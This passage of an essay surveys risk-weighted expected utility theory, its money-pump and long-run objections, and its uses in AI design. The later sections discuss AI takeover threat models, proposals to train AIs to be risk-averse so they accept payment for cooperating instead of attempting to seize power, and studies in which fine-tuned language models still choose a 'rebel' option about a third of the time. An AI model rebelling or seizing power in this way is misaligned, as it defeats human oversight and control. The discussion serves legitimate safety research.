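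On the other view, a person is a single agent over time who can choose a whole plan, so she should choose resolutely, accept the bonus and take A, for a total of 1.005. Buchak concedes that an REU theorist can't combine sophisticated choice with the claim that a person is answerable for dominated plans as well as single acts.

The reply succeeds against the charge that a particular choice was a mistake, but it is weaker as a defence of the preferences themselves. An agent who must treat her later self as another person with different priorities has a problem that an EU maximizer with stable tastes doesn't have, which can leave her without information she could have used.

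### Acting against a present preference

Resolute choice avoids the loss, but it requires the agent to take an option she values less than the alternative. In the same example, the resolute agent has accepted the bonus and learns that the winning ticket is among the first eleven, so the 89 tickets that made A attractive can no longer win. She must still follow her plan and take A, now worth 1.005, although she values B, with the bonus, at 1.658.

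Gustafsson argues that it is irrational for the agent to take A here. If her preferences already cover everything she cares about, then following the plan means choosing what she thinks is worse, all things considered. She had a reason to adopt the plan, since it was better than having no plan, but her alternative now is B, which she prefers to A.

Gustafsson also considers three ways the agent could keep to her plan. She might change her preferences when she adopts it, so that she later prefers A. He thinks this supports his side, because if she has to replace her preferences to escape exploitation, they seem to have been irrational to begin with. She might instead make herself unable to deviate, but the original problem doesn't include that option. Or she might care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson sees no reason to care about a past decision once the considerations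 behind it no longer apply.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, takes the opposite view of resolute choice. If only the utilities of outcomes express a person's goals, she can act against a preference between gambles without acting against any of her goals. That fits Buchak's account of risk attitudes, which concern the choice of means. It fits less well with her defense of risk-avoidance, which was that a person may settle for herself how much a guarantee matters. Once the resolute agent has the information, she has to follow her earlier answer to that question instead of her present one. Gustafsson's objection isn't decisive against someone who thinks that reason governs plans rather than single acts. But it does show that REU maximizers must either hold this view or accept refusing free information.

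### Parts of a gamble with no fixed value

The reversals happen because the value of part of a gamble depends on the rest of it. Briggs's second objection is that this makes ordinary decisions harder to simplify. Suppose a customer doesn't know whether a frozen yogurt is cursed, whether it comes with a free topping, or whether the topping contains a certain additive. Buying it has a utility between −50 and −30 if it is cursed and between 10 and 30 if it isn't. Not buying it has a utility of 0. An EU maximizer can average the cursed cases into one number and the others into another, then decide using those two numbers. She could also divide the cases by topping. Briggs argues that an REU maximizer can't simplify the decision this way, because the value of the cursed cases depends on what happens in the others.

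Buchak shows that the objection is only partly right. An REU maximizer can evaluate groups of cases separately if the groups don't overlap in rank. Every cursed case is worse than every uncursed one, so she can separate those two groups as long as the probability of a curse stays fixed. She can't separate the cases by topping, because those with a topping have utilities of −50, −30, 10 and 30, which overlap in rank with the −45 and 15 of those without. Buchak suggests that this is sensible, because the customer should be thinking mainly about the curse.

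Her answer works for the yogurt example, but people most often need to separate the decision in front of them from the rest of their lives. Those don't separate by rank, because the better lunch can fall in the worse year.

A related objection uses Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all. James Joyce's example concerns a missed gain. Jacob values money linearly and has r(p) = p². One bookie will sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 happens. Another will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. If Jacob judges the offers separately, he will pay at most 9 cents for the bet and wants at least 51 cents to sell it, so he refuses both offers and misses a sure gain of 40 cents. Buchak replies that Jacob should consider the offers he expects as well as the one he has. If he knows about the second bookie, he will buy the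 first bet as part of a plan to take both offers. If he doesn't, he misses the 40 cents through ignorance, not irrationality. This seems a good answer, but it commits her to judging each bet together with the others that a person expects to face.

### One coin flip or a hundred

Thoma asks what happens when a person does this for her whole life. She starts with a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson described in 1963. He had offered a colleague a coin flip in which the colleague would either win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such flips. Samuelson proved that an EU maximizer can't consistently give both answers if he would refuse the single flip at every level of wealth he might reach during the hundred flips. Yet both answers seem sensible, since the chance of losing money over a hundred flips is below 0.5%.

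REU appears to vindicate the colleague. If he values money linearly and r(p) = p², one flip is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25 to him. Two flips together are still worth less than nothing, but three are worth accepting:

| Number of flips | Expected gain | REU | REU per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.40 | $3.10 |
| 10 | $500 | $236 | $23.60 |
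| 100 | $5,000 | $4,155 | $41.50 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $491,500 | $49.15 |

(Thoma gives $4,004.56 for a hundred flips, but the exact sum is about $4,155.)

With r(p) = p², REU is again the average of the worse of two plays of the series. Wins and losses mostly cancel out in a long series, so the gap between the two totals typically grows with the square root of the number of flips. The deduction for risk is about $85 times that square root, while the expected gain grows by $50 with every flip, so the deduction per flip shrinks towards zero. The same happens with any continuous risk function, because the average gain per flip becomes almost certain to be close to $50 as the series gets longer.

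Suppose the colleague gets one offer a day for a hundred days and learns each result before the next offer. If he is sophisticated, he knows he will refuse on the last day, so he treats the day before as a single flip and refuses that too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so he refuses every offer. At the outset, he would pay up to $4,155 to be forced to accept. A resolute colleague accepts on most days, though his best plan may include refusing a flip after certain results.

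But a resolute person has no reason to consider only a hundred days. Decision theorists commonly hold that a simplified decision is rational only if the person has reason to think she would decide the same way if she considered everything relevant. For a resolute REU maximizer, that includes all the risks she will ever choose to take. Thoma imagines a commuter who can cycle, which is reliable, or take a train that may be early or late. If the train has the same utilities as Samuelson's flip, she will cycle when she plans two journeys at a time and take the train when she plans three. She will also take the train if she plans two journeys together with a risky lunch. If she plans her whole life, she will treat small risks almost exactly as an EU maximizer would. Thoma notes that the colleague who refused one flip had probably accepted worse odds that same day by keeping retirement savings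 in stocks.

The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on resolute choice. Bob's other finances vary with a standard deviation of $10,000, so the risk of a single flip lowers its value to him by only about 63 cents, to about $49.37. He would accept it even if he never got another offer.

An REU theorist could allow people to frame their choices more narrowly, one at a time or a day at a time. Thoma argues that the theory would then give very little guidance about what anyone should do. The same risk function permits the colleague to accept all the flips, some of them or none, depending on how he groups them. A very cautious person who thinks in decades may take more risks than a bold one who thinks in days. Buchak meant the risk function to describe a lasting trait, somewhere between prudence and daring. If choices depend this much on framing, the function describes a trait only in combination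 with a habit of framing, and the theory doesn't specify which habits are rational. Relaxing the demand for resoluteness has much the same effect.

### Where caution survives

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, accepts much of this. Thoma had conjectured that a long run of different gambles works like a long run of identical ones, and Wilkinson proves it for continuous risk functions, given limits on how much the later gambles vary. Under these conditions, if one option has a higher expected value than another, an REU maximizer will prefer it once enough other risks follow. He also shows that sophisticated choosers often choose as EU maximizers do, because the risks they expect to take later already make them less averse to the present one.

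His defence of REU depends on the exceptions. One is a choice between options of equal expected value, where a risk-avoidant person takes the safer option however often she faces the choice. This is true but matters little, because when she faces many other risks, a small improvement in the riskier option is enough to make her choose it.

An agent may also not live long enough to make the required number of repeated choices. Wilkinson compares a donation that is certain to cure one person of blindness with one that has a 1% chance of curing 101. With r(p) = p², he says, 11 repetitions are enough to make the riskier donation better. The correct number is about 320,000, which ought to help his case. But he assumes, for simplicity, that nothing else of value is uncertain. If the donor cares about everyone with the disease, and the number cured by other people varies independently with a standard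 deviation above roughly 2,850, she should prefer the riskier donation the first time.

Wilkinson adds that people who are more averse to risk can still be cautious in the everyday cases that motivated REU, and that the attitudes required aren't extreme given how many risks people face. This is hard to accept for small gambles. If Bob has the risk function r(p) = p¹⁰⁰ and the same $10,000 standard deviation, he still values Samuelson's flip at about $47. With no other risks in his life, he would refuse to stake $100 on a coin flip for any prize below 10³² dollars.

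His case is stronger for the end of life and for very high stakes. A sophisticated chooser who faces her last decision has no later gambles to offset its risk, so she may leave her money more cautiously than an EU maximizer would. Later gambles also do little to offset the risk of a large enough gamble. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² will later face 10,000 coin flips that pay 0 or 2 units of value each. Their total has a standard deviation of only 100. If she must first choose between a sure 1,000 and an even chance of 2,500 or nothing, she takes the sure 1,000. Relative to the expected total of the later flips, the sure 1,000 is worth about 944 to her and the gamble about 597, although the gamble's expected value is 1,250.

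Wilkinson is concerned with decisions such as whether to start a war or how to direct a country's foreign aid. Thoma's argument is about small stakes, so the two can agree about what REU recommends in these cases. They disagree about whether differing from EU in these cases is enough to make REU a real alternative to it. Wilkinson seems right that it is, since two moral theories that agreed about nearly everything except when to go to war would still be different theories. But Samuelson's colleague would need some other justification for turning down the coin flip.

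## Could an AI agent coherently maximize risk-weighted expected utility?

Many writers on AI safety have assumed that advanced AI systems will end up maximizing EU whatever their developers intend. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2007. On this view, an agent that doesn't maximize EU will sometimes follow a dominated strategy and lose out. A capable agent would notice these losses and correct the preferences behind them until its choices fitted the EU formula. If this "coherence argument" works, no capable AI system would keep maximizing REU for long.

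The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems people cite for the argument don't support it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who satisfies their four axioms maximizes EU, but it doesn't follow that an agent who breaks one of them will lose anything. The same goes for Savage's theorem. Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, and an REU maximizer's beliefs are ordinary probabilities.

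The complete class theorem from statistics does connect dominance with EU, but its standard for a policy is the average result in each state of the world, including any randomizing the agent does. Suppose an agent can take 4 units of utility for sure, bet on heads, or bet on tails, where a winning bet yields 10 and a losing bet yields nothing. Choosing a bet at random averages 5 however the coin lands, so the sure 4 counts as dominated. But the agent would face an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth only 2.5 to an REU maximizer with r(p) = p². The theorem assumes that policies should be judged by their averages, which is the point in dispute.

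The main reply to Thornley is that money-pump arguments such as Gustafsson's supply the missing step from violating the axioms to incurring losses. Thornley answers that these arguments rest on debatable assumptions. His counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences, which has no preference between two options even after one of them is slightly improved. Such an agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and this never requires it to act against a preference. An REU maximizer can't use this defence, because its preferences are complete and Gustafsson's scheme offers it swaps that it strictly prefers. So Thornley's objection shows that EU maximization isn't mathematically inevitable, but it doesn't refute the money-pump argument against REU.

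### Three standards of coherence

Whether an REU maximizer is coherent depends on the standard. A weak standard is that a single formula represents all its preferences, which Buchak's theorem guarantees. A stronger standard is that it never picks a dominated option in a single decision, which it meets as long as r is strictly increasing. The most demanding standard is that its choices over time never form a dominated sequence.

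Suppose a coin toss pays an agent $100 on heads. On tails, the agent can take $40 or toss again for $100 or nothing. If it values money linearly and has the risk function r(p) = p², planning to toss again gives a 75% chance of $100 and is worth $56.25. Planning to take the $40 is worth 40 + 0.25 × 60 = $55. But once the coin lands tails, another toss is worth only $25, so the agent prefers the $40.

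A sophisticated agent foresees this change, so it would pay up to $1.25 beforehand to have the $40 withdrawn. That sequence is dominated, because the agent could toss again for free. A resolute agent tosses again after tails and pays nothing. It ranks whole plans by REU, which never puts a dominated plan first, so it meets all three standards. However, it must carry out plans it would no longer choose.

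### The 2026 dispute over commitment

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, argues that this drawback is acceptable. It starts from the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 derivation of independence from two conditions: an agent must carry out the plans it makes, and each of its choices must depend only on what can still happen. According to the post, the first condition is enough to prevent a money pump, so an agent can drop the second and safely violate independence.

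Thornley pointed out in the comments that a sophisticated agent can still pay for something it could have kept for free, and the post's author added a correction. Thornley also raised Gustafsson's objection that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or replace them. The author answered that an agent can have preferences only about whole trajectories. These preferences stay the same at every step, so the agent never acts against them.

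The post's example of such an agent comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, in which agents maximize the long-run growth rate of their wealth. Commenters doubted that this agent violates independence, because when gains compound it chooses as an EU maximizer with logarithmic utility would. The author replied that the agent and the log-utility maximizer differ when gains add rather than compound.

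REU is a cleaner test because it certainly violates independence. An REU maximizer with preferences only about whole plans would toss again after tails because heads would have paid $100, even though the first toss can no longer land heads. This is consistent, though it may seem strange. The post quotes a 2022 comment by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who thinks the standard arguments for utility wrongly assume that an agent stops caring about possibilities once it has ruled them out.

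This answer to Gustafsson works for an agent built this way, but the agent then needs a fixed starting point from which to compare plans. If its plans begin before the first toss, it tosses again, and if they begin after tails, it takes the $40. The risk function doesn't determine the starting point, so the developers would have to choose it, and their choice would affect how cautious the agent is.

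In a 2009 LessWrong post, *Expected Utility Without the Independence Axiom*, Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent who expects many independent lotteries of limited spread should care almost entirely about their averages, even without the independence axiom. Thoma later developed a similar long-run argument. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that Armstrong's result requires gains to add together, whereas investment gains compound.

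This objection holds for REU. Suppose a bet multiplies everything an agent owns by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability, for an average gain of 5%. With linear utility and r(p) = p², one such bet is worth 82.5% of the agent's starting wealth. A series of any length in which the agent stakes everything each time is also worth less than its starting wealth. An EU maximizer with linear utility would accept every bet.

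### Building an REU maximizer

Developers can already build agents of this kind. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, usually to maximize its average total reward. Risk-sensitive versions replace the average with a distortion risk measure, which is the REU formula with reward in place of utility. When r is convex, the measure is called spectral. The best-known example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes up to some fraction. If that fraction is one half, r(p) is 0 up to p = ½ and 2p − 1 after that. Because r is flat up to p = ½, the agent ignores improvements to its best outcomes.

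Researchers have used CVaR to train language models. In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues used it to improve a model's worst responses instead of its average ones, with the level of caution fixed during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose level of caution can be set each time it runs, including to levels not used in training.

CVaR produces the same reversal as r(p) = p² in the coin example. Judged by the worst half of outcomes, planning to toss again after tails is worth $50 and planning to take the $40 is worth $40. Once tails has come up, tossing again is worth nothing, so taking the $40 is better. The agent's behavior therefore depends on how its developers train it. If they score complete runs from the first toss, it learns to toss again after tails. This is resolute choice, and it requires no willpower because the agent executes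 the policy it learned.

Developers can instead apply the risk measure separately at each step, working back from the end. The agent then takes the $40 after tails and never disagrees with its earlier plan, but it no longer maximizes REU over final outcomes. With r(p) = p², it values a 75% chance of $100 on a single draw at $56.25. If the same chance is split into two coin tosses, with the second only after tails, its value to the agent falls to 25 + 0.25 × 75 = $43.75. The agent would therefore pay up to $12.50 to replace the two tosses with the single draw.

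### How language models choose

Current language models weren't designed around either rule, so their choices give some evidence about whether more capable systems drift towards EU. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered directly. The main score combines all four axioms, so it doesn't measure independence separately.

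Tak and colleagues also estimated how one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, weights probabilities when it chooses between a sure sum and a gamble for a single prize. In this setting, the weighting function plays the role of r. Without an emotional prompt, the function was close to r(p) = p, and the model nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff. When prompted to act afraid, the model almost never gambled, and the function became strongly convex. Adding a "fear" signal to its internal activations had a milder effect.

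Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found a similar divide in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. Reasoning models chose more rationally under risk than conversational ones, and their choices changed little with the order of the options or whether they were described as gains or losses. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor.

These results fit a modest version of the coherence argument, in which better reasoning brings a model closer to EU. But the models may have just learned to calculate averages when they see a textbook gamble, which is different from abandoning other preferences because they lead to losses. The fear prompts also show that a few words can move a reasoning model far from r(p) = p.

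### Two designs for a cautious AI

Developers might want a cautious AI so that it acts as its user would. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of Kate, whose AI assistant plans her dinner. She likes restaurant A more than twice as much as restaurant B, but she chooses B because she is certain of a table there and has only a 50% chance of one at A. If A is worth 2.5 times as much to her as B and getting no table is worth nothing, an assistant that maximizes EU would try A. One with the risk function r(p) = p² would value trying A at 0.625 times a meal at B, so it would book B.

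Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss REU as a theory of how people should choose, but they advise developers not to treat any formal theory as the truth about a user's attitudes to risk, because different methods of measuring those attitudes give inconsistent results. They also argue that an assistant that represents its user should copy the user's attitude to risk, while developers may set or limit the attitude of an assistant that serves as a tool.

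In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill propose training AI systems to have diminishing utility for resources such as money and computing power, so that an AI with harmful goals would prefer a modest payment for cooperating over a risky attempt to seize power. Their preferred form is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with utility u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw) for wealth w. Such an agent maximizes EU and satisfies independence. Its attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich it is or on other, independent risks.

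Both kinds of agent can prefer a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100, but they value packages of independent gambles differently. The table illustrates this with a calculation that appears in neither paper. The REU agent has linear utility and r(p) = p², and the CARA agent has α = 0.01 per dollar. Each figure is the sure sum that the agent finds as good as the whole package.

| Number of gambles | Sure alternative | Value to REU agent | Value to CARA agent |
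|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $25 | $38 |
| 7 | $280 | $277 | $266 |
| 8 | $320 | $321 | $304 |
| 100 | $4,000 | $4,718 | $3,799 |

The REU agent refuses up to seven gambles but accepts eight. The CARA agent's values are additive, so if it refuses one gamble, it refuses any number of them.

The REU agent may not need eight offers before it gambles. Like Bob, it would choose a single gamble over the $40 if its other resources were uncertain enough. Eight copies of the agent could also take one gamble each, with the same result as one agent taking eight, if they care about their combined winnings and expect to choose alike. Thornley and MacAskill consider it a practical advantage that the CARA agent's choices don't depend on such things, because developers can reward the right choice in training without knowing what else the agent owns or expects to receive.

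This is a reason to be careful with REU in an assistant like Kate's. An assistant that learns r from its user's answers to single questions, then applies it to thousands of decisions at once, will take nearly all the small risks that the user refused. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a related conflict in retirement saving, where caution about each investment can leave someone with less money in old age. The REU formula doesn't determine whether the assistant should follow the user's single answers or her long-term interests, because that depends on what she wants from the assistant.

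For preventing rebellion, the difference is much larger. In an example from Thornley and MacAskill, an AI thinks that rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that people have a 51% chance of honouring their promise to pay it. Failure or a broken promise leaves it with nothing. Applying REU to the same case gives these minimum payments:

| Agent | Payment needed to secure cooperation |
|---|---|
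| Linear utility, r(p) = p | 98% of what a successful rebellion would gain |
| Linear utility, r(p) = p² | 96% of what a successful rebellion would gain |
| CARA with α = 0.01, r(p) = p | about $394 |
| CARA with α = 0.01, r(p) = p² | about $325 |

The risk function barely lowers the payment that the linear agent requires, because it discounts the uncertain payment almost as heavily as the uncertain rebellion. Even a guaranteed payment would have to be a quarter of what the rebellion could gain. A small payment is enough for the CARA agent because its utility has an upper limit, so a vast fortune is worth little more to it than a few hundred dollars. An REU agent's utility can also have an upper limit, and the last row shows that its risk function then lowers the required payment further.

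CARA achieves this through the kind of extreme caution that Rabin considered absurd in people. With α = 0.01, the agent would refuse to risk $70 on a fair coin flip, however large the prize. Thornley and MacAskill accept that such preferences seem unwise, but they think a capable AI would have no reason to abandon them, because they don't expose it to the usual money pumps or to long-run arguments. CARA therefore has an advantage over REU if the developers' aim is safety.

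### From small stakes to large ones

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to seize power, so any caution it learns from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether it does, using constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) as the target. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it choices between a likely modest payoff ("cooperate") and a less likely but astronomically large one ("rebel"). The largest stakes were 98 orders of magnitude above those in training.

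Before training, the model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time at astronomical stakes. Training on worked examples of cautious choices raised this to around 70%, whether or not the examples included exact ties between options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activations raised it to 39%. Even the best versions still chose to rebel about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other models, but concluded that the caution wasn't yet consistent enough to serve as a reliable failsafe.

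Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described a cautious character in the first person and trained four models to behave as if that description were always in their instructions. The training included no menus of numerical gambles. When they changed the format of the test, their best versions of two Qwen models made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained with the earlier methods. On two Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. As a side effect, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

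A model that takes the sure $40 in one of these tests could have learned either kind of caution. Developers could tell which by offering it a choice between a package of eight of the gambles and a sure $320. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would take the $320, while an REU agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² would take the package.
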